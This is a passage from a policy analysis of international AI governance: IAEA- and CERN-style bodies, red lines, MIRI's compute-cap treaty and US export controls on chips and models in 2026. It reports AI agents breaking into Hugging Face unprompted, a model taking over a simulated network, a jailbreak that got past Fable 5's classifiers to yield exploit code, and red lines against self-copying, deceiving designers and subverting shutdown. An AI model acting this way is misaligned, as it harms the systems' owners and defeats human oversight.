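Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, accepts that a finished model is intangible, but argues that inspectors can watch the training. A frontier training run needs an enormous building full of chips, and many steps in the chip supply chain depend on only one to three companies. By comparison, each type of equipment on the main nuclear export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This is a good answer as long as dangerous models need huge training runs. Belfield himself says the case would weaken if algorithms improved significantly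 or developers could spread training over many sites. Algorithms have improved, as the comparison of Kimi K2.5 with GPT-5 suggests. Watching the largest data centers may catch the first model with a dangerous ability and miss the cheaper ones that follow. (Whether inspectors could do even this without learning secrets is the subject of a later section.)

A second, less discussed problem with the comparison is that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires IAEA inspections only in countries that have pledged not to acquire nuclear weapons. The five recognized nuclear powers, including the US and China, accept inspections voluntarily and only at sites they choose. An AI agency would have to start with the US and China, because most frontier models are there. The IAEA also refers serious violations to the Security Council, where both countries have a veto.

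Politicians still like the nuclear analogy. In September 2026 a candidate to succeed Guterres as UN chief called for AI to be regulated in a similar way to nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Researchers have become more cautious about the analogy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that most analyses stress its limits, and that several recommend combining parts of the IAEA with parts of other bodies.

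Newer proposals try to show how an inspecting agency could come about. Belfield would build it in five phases:

1. National AI safety institutes test frontier models.
2. The institutes share data and methods.
3. Governments agree on common safeguards at AI summits.
4. The agency checks whether companies and states keep to them.
5. Inspectors try out audits of data centers.

He wrote this in September 2024, when Washington was friendlier to the idea. The institutes have since done a lot of testing, but the summits in Paris and New Delhi produced no common safeguards, so the plan is stuck at the third phase.

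*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a faster plan from 2025, in which the US and China would start negotiating immediately and the UN would convene an agency by 2028. It adds that any such plan must specify what inspectors would certify, what would trigger closer scrutiny and how the response to a violation would escalate. The last is the hardest to settle if the violator can veto the response.

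### Emergencies and shared benefits

Emergency response has attracted fewer proposals, though it may be the easiest job to start with. Maas and Villalobos suggest learning from the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It requires a country to tell the IAEA and neighboring countries about an accident that could spread radiation across borders. An AI version could require a country to pass on a developer's report of an escaped agent or stolen weights. Warnings can give a hospital or a power company time to disconnect systems or install a fix, though they don't stop a model that is already out of its developer's control.

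Sharing benefits is partly a way to persuade countries to accept the rest of the agency's work. The IAEA helps its members with nuclear energy and medicine, and Belfield would give an AI agency a similar double mandate. Ho and colleagues suggest a body that buys or develops models for poorer countries, much as the alliance Gavi negotiates bulk vaccine purchases. They warn that access alone would not help countries without reliable infrastructure or trained people, and that access might spread dangerous abilities.

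Open-weight models have since weakened this bargain. A government has little reason to accept inspections in exchange for a model when it can download a slightly older one for free. Computing power would be a better offer because it is still scarce, and participants at the Barbados summit asked for it. China has also begun to compete for this role through WAICO.

### A joint laboratory like CERN

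CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets countries share machines that few could afford alone. Several people want a "CERN for AI," but they mean different things by it. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* cites a catalogue of 14 proposals and three existing projects that have used the label, ranging from an institute that tests models to a joint project that builds them.

Ho and colleagues' version is a large safety research project whose scientists would have plenty of computing power and access to leading companies' models. The companies might refuse to give access, because researchers could copy a model or learn how to reproduce it. Outsiders can do some of the work, such as designing tests, through an API. Studying a model's internal workings requires the weights, but an older model may be good enough. The project could also do harm by drawing safety researchers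 away from the companies, where they can influence new models directly.

Other proposals would replace the race with joint development. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, argues for merging frontier AI efforts into a single secure and transparent project. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) would put frontier training in one facility and have an inspecting agency supervise the release of the resulting models. Some leaders of the field like the idea. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, saying it was always his dream that researchers would "collaborate, you know, in a scientific way" as human-level AI approached.

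CERN is a strange model for a merged international AI project. Its founding convention forbids military work and requires it to make its results public, while the AI project would have to guard its model weights and would produce something militaries want. The project would also have to persuade companies to hand over their main business, which CERN never had to do.

A third group wants a joint laboratory for countries other than the US and China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that these "bridge powers" build frontier models together, with CERN and the European aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. The Paris Peace Forum, which published it, puts the US share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. Public AI (2025) also prefers the comparison with Airbus. Airbus would be a better precedent than CERN because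 it was built to sell products.

 

Cost is the obvious difficulty. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimated that a European project would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips to compete with leading companies by 2026. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, doubts that middle powers are set up to compete at all, and notes that even xAI has ended up renting computing power to Anthropic. The narrow gap between Chinese and American models is some evidence that they could, since following the leaders seems to be much cheaper than leading. But a laboratory that succeeded would also add a competitor to the race, so the case for it rests more on independence than on safety.

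### Four objections

An agency may be too slow to keep up with AI. The IAEA opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961 and gained its strongest inspection powers only in 1997, while open-weight models trail the frontier by months. Trager and colleagues reply that 52 governments negotiated ICAO's founding convention in about a month in 1944. They suggest that a private or public-private body could update the standards faster than a UN agency. Governments can found an organization quickly when they agree on its purpose, but keeping its rules current is harder, and a private body would have less authority over governments that had no part in writing the rules.

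Great powers may also capture the agency. The IAEA reserves seats on its board for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues consider the same for AI. This would give Washington and Beijing extra influence over rules meant to restrain them, though they probably would not join otherwise. Seats for other countries and independent experts would help, but they could not make either power accept a decision it strongly opposed.

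Poorer countries have reason to worry about exclusion. The IAIO is modelled partly on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of about 40 members that sets rules against money laundering and publicly lists countries that fall short. Pakistan, which is not a member, was on its "grey list" from 2018 to 2022. Trager and colleagues propose giving poorer countries board seats, technical help and access to the IAIO's monitoring service. The help and monitoring would make the rules easier to follow, but Dar's complaint at the Security Council was about who writes them, so the board seats matter most, provided they come with real votes.

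The objection about leaks is the hardest to answer. An inspector who learns how a company trains its models could pass the method to a rival. The IAIO design reduces this risk by leaving company inspections to national regulators, but then countries have to trust each other's regulators. China would have to believe an American agency's account of OpenAI, and the US a Chinese agency's account of Moonshot. Changing a standard could also expose secrets. If a company finds a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, the IAIO should lower its threshold, but explaining why would reveal that the method exists. A state could recommend the change without giving its reasons, as intelligence agencies sometimes do with the IAEA. Trager and colleagues concede that such measures would not fully solve the problem.

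### Which designs need both the US and China?

| Design | Needed from the start? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific panel | Neither | The UN panel already works despite US opposition |
| Emergency warnings | Neither, though both would add a lot | Any country can report what it knows |
| Certification among allies | Neither, but the US matters greatly | A smaller group can set rules for its own market |
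| Worldwide certification | Both | Members could not easily cut off either one |
| Inspection of frontier training | Both | Neither is likely to admit inspectors while the other refuses |
| Safety research laboratory | Neither government | It needs access to good models, which could be open-weight |
| Single frontier project | Both | Otherwise the one left out keeps racing |
| Middle-power laboratory | Neither | Independence from both is the purpose |
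| Benefit sharing | Neither | Donors can begin with the resources they have |

Some researchers would start the more ambitious designs without China. Belfield proposes a joint frontier project led by the US and its allies, leaving agreements with adversaries to the final phase. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favors an international project over one led by the UN, because it would be more feasible and less vulnerable to Security Council deadlock. It also acknowledges that China would be less likely to take part, which could lead to racing or conflict. Ho and colleagues see a similar trade-off in any club of like-minded countries, which can decide faster but may find it harder to bring in others later.

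A UN framework convention on AI safety could include every country from the start. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed one in September 2026, according to *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026). He thought it was too late to ask for a pause, but that institutions to set safeguards and standards would help. A framework convention usually starts with general aims and regular meetings, and leaves the demanding rules to later agreements. This makes it easier to join, but members commit to less. The United States ratified the UN's climate framework convention in 1992 but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits on emissions.

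## What would a treaty limiting AI development contain?

A treaty that limits AI development has to specify what it forbids, whereas a framework convention can leave the hard rules for later. The narrowest proposals forbid certain uses of AI but don't restrict what developers can build. The broadest would halt the training of more capable general-purpose models worldwide, possibly for decades.

### Bans on uses

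Governments have banned uses of a technology before. A 1995 protocol bans using or transferring lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, but not developing or testing them. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons, the first item on Amodei's list, would work much the same way. A treaty on autonomous weapons might too. At a New York forum in September 2026, ministers and UN officials urged states to start negotiating one that November.

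Such bans are fairly easy to agree on, because no country has to give up a model and few governments want to defend the forbidden use. They do little to stop people who already ignore the law, and nothing to prevent accidents, such as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone at the company ordering them to.

### Red lines

A red line can also cover an AI system's own behavior. A World Economic Forum article (2025) lists examples such as an AI system copying itself without permission, breaking into computer systems, and helping people develop weapons of mass destruction.

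Chinese and Western scientists wrote an early list of limits on AI at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that, by IDAIS's account, ran from Oxford in 2023 through Beijing and Venice to Shanghai in 2025. Their March 2024 statement from Beijing proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly increase its own power, help make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, or deceive its designers about any of these things. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, both Turing Award winners, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

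In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. Some signatories had worked at Baidu, Anthropic, xAI or Google DeepMind (eWeek, *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*). The rights group GPD (2026) asked the co-chairs of the UN's Global Dialogue in July to put red lines in its official outcomes. In September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*). But governments will almost certainly miss the 2026 deadline, since Guterres was still asking in late November for a framework within another year.

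Negotiators would have to decide whether a red line concerns what a model does or what it can do. OpenAI's agents crossed a line on behavior in July when they broke into Hugging Face, and by then countries could only have used a treaty to assign blame. A line on capability would apply earlier, but it could also ban useful models. The skills that let GPT-6.2 Astra take over AISI's simulated network also help defenders find vulnerabilities in their own networks.

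### Pauses that depend on tests

A conditional treaty would set a procedure for applying capability red lines. Governments would agree on which tests to run, which results would require a developer to stop training, and what evidence the developer would need to resume. The Seoul commitments have roughly this structure, except that each company writes and applies its own conditions.

According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily paused training on their new models in summer 2026 after the break-ins that summer, and largely restarted it once they had strengthened internal safeguards.

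A treaty that paused training after a bad test result would need someone other than the company to decide when training could restart. It would also have to specify whether only that company must pause or all developers must. Pausing only that company would give every developer a reason to test less rigorously, while pausing everyone would lead rivals to dispute the test that halted them.

### Bans on superintelligence

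In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) argues for a ban now instead of after another warning shot. Miotti heads the nonprofit ControlAI, which drafted a British bill with the same aim. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, and Out-Law notes that such bills very rarely become law.

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence (Sanders, 2026). Three days later, in September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

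Both bills define the AI they cover by its abilities. The American one covers systems that surpass human intelligence, could overthrow governments or can subvert shutdown commands, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*. The British one covers AI that could seriously damage national security by subverting or displacing human authorities. An inspector at a data center could not easily tell whether a half-trained model would meet either definition.

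A limit on compute is easier to check. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which Miotti co-wrote, proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, enforced through a cap on compute. The proposal was modeled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

### The MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has worked out a compute limit in much more detail. It believes that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles for the US and China to adopt first and other countries to join. It describes many of its numbers as best guesses that would need further study.

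Article I forbids parties to develop superintelligence or to let anyone else do so in their territory. The draft defines it as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the working limits concern compute:

| Training compute | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
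| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The draft defines post-training as any training after a model's initial run, including further training of models older than the agreement. In the monitored band, a developer must submit its code, data and compute estimate before it starts training. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities, so the draft combines a cap with a conditional pause. It allows exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

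Trager and colleagues had suggested the same 10^24 FLOP as a threshold for licensing. It is a severe threshold for a ban, since between 50 and 100 existing models were above it in mid-2025, by Scher and colleagues' count. Companies could keep running those models but could not train new ones of that size.

### The cap applied to one model

Training the first section's example model, with 1 trillion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens, takes 120 times as much compute as the cap allows. If its developer kept all the training data, it would have to shrink the model to about 8 billion active parameters:

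10^24 ÷ (6 × 2 × 10^13) ≈ 8.3 × 10^9

The developer could instead keep the trillion parameters and train on about 170 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the original data. Cutting both parameters and data by a factor of 11 would leave about 91 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens. With today's methods, any of these models would probably be far weaker than the original. If the developer had trained the original before the agreement took effect, it could keep running that model but could post-train it on only about 17 billion tokens.

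Better methods would gradually make the cap less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer could match the example model without exceeding the cap in a little over four years.

### Chips and research

Each party would have 120 days to locate every cluster with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared facility. Large data centers could stay where they are, and owners would keep their chips. Each party would also give the inspecting body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, updated at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Inspectors would monitor chips from the factory onward, and any factory they could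 not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

The 16-chip limit follows from the compute cap. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the ban. The example model would take them about 240 years. (A later section covers how inspectors could tell what the declared chips are doing.)

Article VIII also restricts research, because better methods weaken the cap. It covers major improvements to general-purpose training, methods for spreading training over many sites, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. A research division would decide which work could continue under monitoring and which had to stop. Parties could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited work. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

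The draft cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen produced it. But few people knew how to build a bomb in 1946, whereas many AI methods are already public. Scher and colleagues see more promise in monitoring the small number of experts. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations.

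Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the extensive surveillance such a treaty would require. They think the alternative is worse, because if a company built an obedient superintelligence, one to ten people might control it.

### Who decides, and what happens to outsiders

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. The Body's director-general could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

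Under the MIRI draft, a party that suspects cheating can request a challenge inspection, and the suspected country then has 24 hours to open the site. But the Council must first approve the inspection by consensus, so the text, read literally, would let the US or China block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which this article is modeled, has the opposite rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council votes to stop it. If an inspection were blocked under the MIRI draft, each power would have to rely on its own intelligence services.

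Members normally could not sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. Those countries could still rent monitored chips over the internet, unless members decided to end that too. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without joining, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

The draft lets members take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that any country, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to build superintelligence. These actions include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centers. Except in emergencies, members must try measures such as sanctions first. They must also explain any attack publicly and stop once the threat has ended. Other members promise not to treat a measured attack as a provocation.

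A member can leave with 12 months' notice, but must first give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It is hard to imagine the US or China complying.

MIRI had published an earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, to accompany a 2025 book by two of its leaders. The November version gave less power to a central authority and more to the two countries' intelligence agencies. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) has the same compute and chip limits. Scher and colleagues also published the agreement in conference proceedings that July.

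Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to adopt the treaty, so they sketch a gradual route. The US and China would first promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels and notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage.

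### Choosing a trigger

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | The largest runs, before they start | Efficient methods, distillation, and gains from using existing models better |
| Measured capability | Dangerous models of any size | Abilities that tests overlook or a model hides |
| Use | Forbidden acts, with little cost to other users | Accidents, secret projects, and any danger before someone acts |
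| Pace of development | Sudden jumps, including AI speeding up AI research | Slow progress to a dangerous level |

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. Testing the finished model may come too late. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which requires more intrusive monitoring.

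A model's training compute can be known before the run starts, but it is a poor guide to how capable the model will be if it is trained by distillation. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on a frontier model's outputs could stay below the compute cap and be more capable than its compute suggests. To address this, inspectors could leave distillation off the list of approved methods, at least for runs large enough to need approval.

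Proposals to control the pace of AI development became popular in 2026. Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI in September, and Anthropic said it wanted "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed coordinating to slow down recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, while Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants to halt it. To write any of this into a treaty, governments would need something to measure. They could limit how much the largest training run grows each year, which inspectors could check through chips and power use. The share of AI research done by AI itself may be a better warning sign, but outsiders would struggle to observe it.

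A sensible treaty would probably use compute to determine which models need testing, and the test results to determine which may proceed. This would still miss a small model with an unexpected ability.

### The case against a halt

The most obvious drawback is lost benefits. *Superintelligence ban* summarizes critics' warnings that heavy restrictions could slow science, hold back useful automation and push research underground. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using existing models and building narrow tools. This answers only part of the objection, because many scientists and doctors now use general-purpose models, and the draft would ban the next generation of these models.

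Their case therefore depends on the size of the risk. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is enough to justify a halt, which is persuasive to anyone who thinks the risk is about that high. Somebody who thinks the chance is one in ten thousand might reasonably choose the medicines. The length of the halt matters too. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that could last for decades because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe.

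A cap would also preserve the leaders' advantage, because companies with models above 10^24 FLOP could keep running them and nobody else could build an equivalent. China might object that this would lock in an American lead. Tong Zhao, an arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, says Chinese strategists are generally skeptical of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart. But the two countries are months apart, and both would sit on the Council. The rest of the world would lose more. Scher and colleagues don't specify who else might join, and expect countries to negotiate for seats according to their leverage. That is realistic, but Pakistan's foreign minister complained about something similar in September.

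Enforcement by force is the most alarming part of the draft. Scher and colleagues argue that states would attack a project they thought could kill everyone whether or not a treaty allowed it, and that written conditions make misuse less likely. They have a point about members. But a country outside the agreement has not promised to tolerate an attack, and if it has nuclear weapons, bombing its data centers could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft invokes Article 51 of the UN Charter, which protects self-defense "if an armed attack occurs," and a training run is not obviously an armed attack. (Some strategists would rely on threats of sabotage without any treaty, an idea that a later section takes up.)

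Finally, the thresholds may become outdated. The technical body can lower them, but the chip limit would have to fall as well. If methods kept improving threefold a year, the same protection would require a limit of about five H100s after one year and about one after two and a half, so inspectors would soon have to look for ordinary computers. This problem is Scher and colleagues' main reason for restricting research. The cap would therefore work only as long as the research ban held, and the ban is much harder to enforce.

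They judged in November 2025 that the proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but warned that delay could change this. One of their assumptions was that existing models did not seem able to advance AI research much just by running. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist was writing about how to pace AI's improvement of itself. If models already in use can contribute to that improvement, a treaty would also have to monitor how people use them.

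## How does the United States control its frontier models?

No treaty restrains American developers, and the Trump administration does not want one, but it does want to decide what foreigners can get from those developers. Since 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs most US export controls, has limited the AI chips that other countries can buy. In June 2026 it used the same powers to cut foreigners off from two finished models.

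### Chips first

In October 2022 BIS began to require a license for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and it normally refused applications. Nvidia designed slower chips that fell just under the limits, so BIS tightened the limits a year later. The controls also cover chips made in Taiwan, because the factories there use American technology. BIS has aimed to limit the computing power that Chinese companies have for building and running frontier models. It has pursued this aim "in fits and starts," according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

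In January 2025, in President Biden's last days in office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have extended chip licensing to most of the world and included the first American export control on model weights. The control covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and exempted open-weight models. The first section's example model, at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, would just have exceeded that threshold. Exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of the rule, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That month the Trump administration, facing protests from industry and allies, announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the control on weights had almost no practical effect.

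Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated exports largely as an opportunity. It proposed selling friendly countries complete packages of chips, models and software so that they would build on American rather than Chinese technology. It also proposed enforcing the chip controls on adversaries more strictly and encouraged American companies to release open-weight models.

### Licensed sales of the H200

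In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind its best, if the US government received a 25% cut. A month later the Bureau of Industry and Security published the details in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It would now judge each application for the H200 and similar chips on its merits instead of presuming that it should refuse. But shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of those to American customers, and making them may not use factory capacity needed for American orders. Chinese buyers must also check who is using the chips remotely.

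In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could license, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to build up its own chip industry.

### Chips in other countries' data centers

A Chinese company could use American chips without importing them by renting them in a data center in, say, Malaysia. The controls on physical exports did not stop this, as Representative Michael Lawler complained to Congress. His bill to extend export controls to remote access has passed the House, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

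BIS closed much of the gap itself with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule restricts chip exports, so BIS did not have to regulate the rental of computing power directly. A company needs a license to export advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau, or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule classifies customers by where their ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a license.

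BIS also thinks that chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil are especially likely to reach unauthorized users. Exports of advanced chips to those five countries now need a license, unless the buyer is an American company or its subsidiary.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance. To find a chip's score, you multiply its speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 carries out about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the limit comes to roughly 760 chips:

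12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758

At the speed MIRI assumed for similar chips, 760 chips would take about five years to train the example model, but only two and a half months to train the 2025 Alibaba model. The rule should therefore stop a Chinese developer from renting enough chips in one place for a frontier training run, but still allow smaller runs. BIS applies the same limit jointly to data centers networked to work as one, which makes it harder to split a large run among several sites.

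The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the remote access rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen BIS issue a rule it did not write.

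A few days earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis of American technology controls, cites reports that Commerce had paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on November 23. If the reports are right, the main weakness of the chip controls was in Washington, and stricter rules alone won't fix it.

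### The executive order of June 2

In 2026 the government also began to ask for early access to the models themselves. Trump's executive order of June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies to any "covered frontier model." This is a model whose hacking abilities exceed a threshold that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets using classified tests. The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary process, which would work like this:

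1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other partner.
3. The developer and the government choose trusted partners to receive the model next, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

The order also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where the government, AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate finding software vulnerabilities and releasing fixes. This makes early access more useful, because using a model to find a flaw in a bank's software does not protect the bank until someone fixes it.

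RUSI asked whether a cyber review needs 30 days or whether this was simply "the period that proved negotiable." The length was probably a compromise. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order does not explain why the threshold is classified. Secrecy about the test questions is easy to defend. The tests may use vulnerabilities that nobody has fixed yet or show which attacks the NSA fears most, and a developer that knew the questions could tune its model to score just below the threshold. But none of this explains why the government could not describe in general terms what a model must be able to do to be covered. The government may share its assessments with developers, but customers and other countries have no right to see them.

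The order expressly does not authorize any mandatory license for new models. Ten days later Commerce imposed one on Anthropic under a different law.

### The directive of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests likely to help an attacker. A person close to the company told Reuters, in a report carried by teiss, that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

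At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. American export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner in California as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

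Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate cause, however, was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers found the jailbreak and used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

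Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller and older models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if it is right, a Chinese model already offered a Chinese spy everything the jailbreak did, and cutting off foreigners did very little for American security.

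The legal basis was also weak in places. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell a single company that it needs a license for a certain kind of transaction. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users in specific countries. Mayer Brown (2026) thought that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but that requiring a license for every foreigner in the world on that basis was unprecedented. An essay from the Harvard Law Review raised the more basic question of whether the provider of such a service has "exported" anything.

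Anthropic did not challenge the directive in court, but one of its customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it. In a letter, members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation process that the law requires for controls on emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that there had been no review by other agencies and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

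### How the government reversed it

On June 26 the government let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). According to his letter lifting the controls, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on procedures for Mythos, Fable and future models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or circumstances changed, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced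 AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and a large amount of computing power. Some of this built on earlier cooperation, but Anthropic promised early access while its products were banned, within a month of the executive order that had made such access voluntary.

Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks, so that developers and governments can agree on which ones are serious. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on added ability. A shared scale might have prevented the shutdown,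 but only if Commerce had agreed to be guided by it.

### GPT-5.6 and the rules since

In late June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the public launch. "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal," Altman wrote. Some accounts describe this as an extension of the restrictions on Anthropic, but Sobhan describes a request with no licensing order behind it. Given those earlier restrictions, OpenAI still had good reason to treat the request as binding.

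The US government has not issued a permanent export rule for models since these episodes. The chip rule of November 2026 removed the Biden administration's export category for model weights, which had remained in the regulations but was not enforced. The agreement that Trump reached with company leaders in September relies mainly on self-regulation. The government therefore now controls models through voluntary reviews, informal requests, and the possibility that BIS will send another company a letter.

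### Is a lead the best protection?

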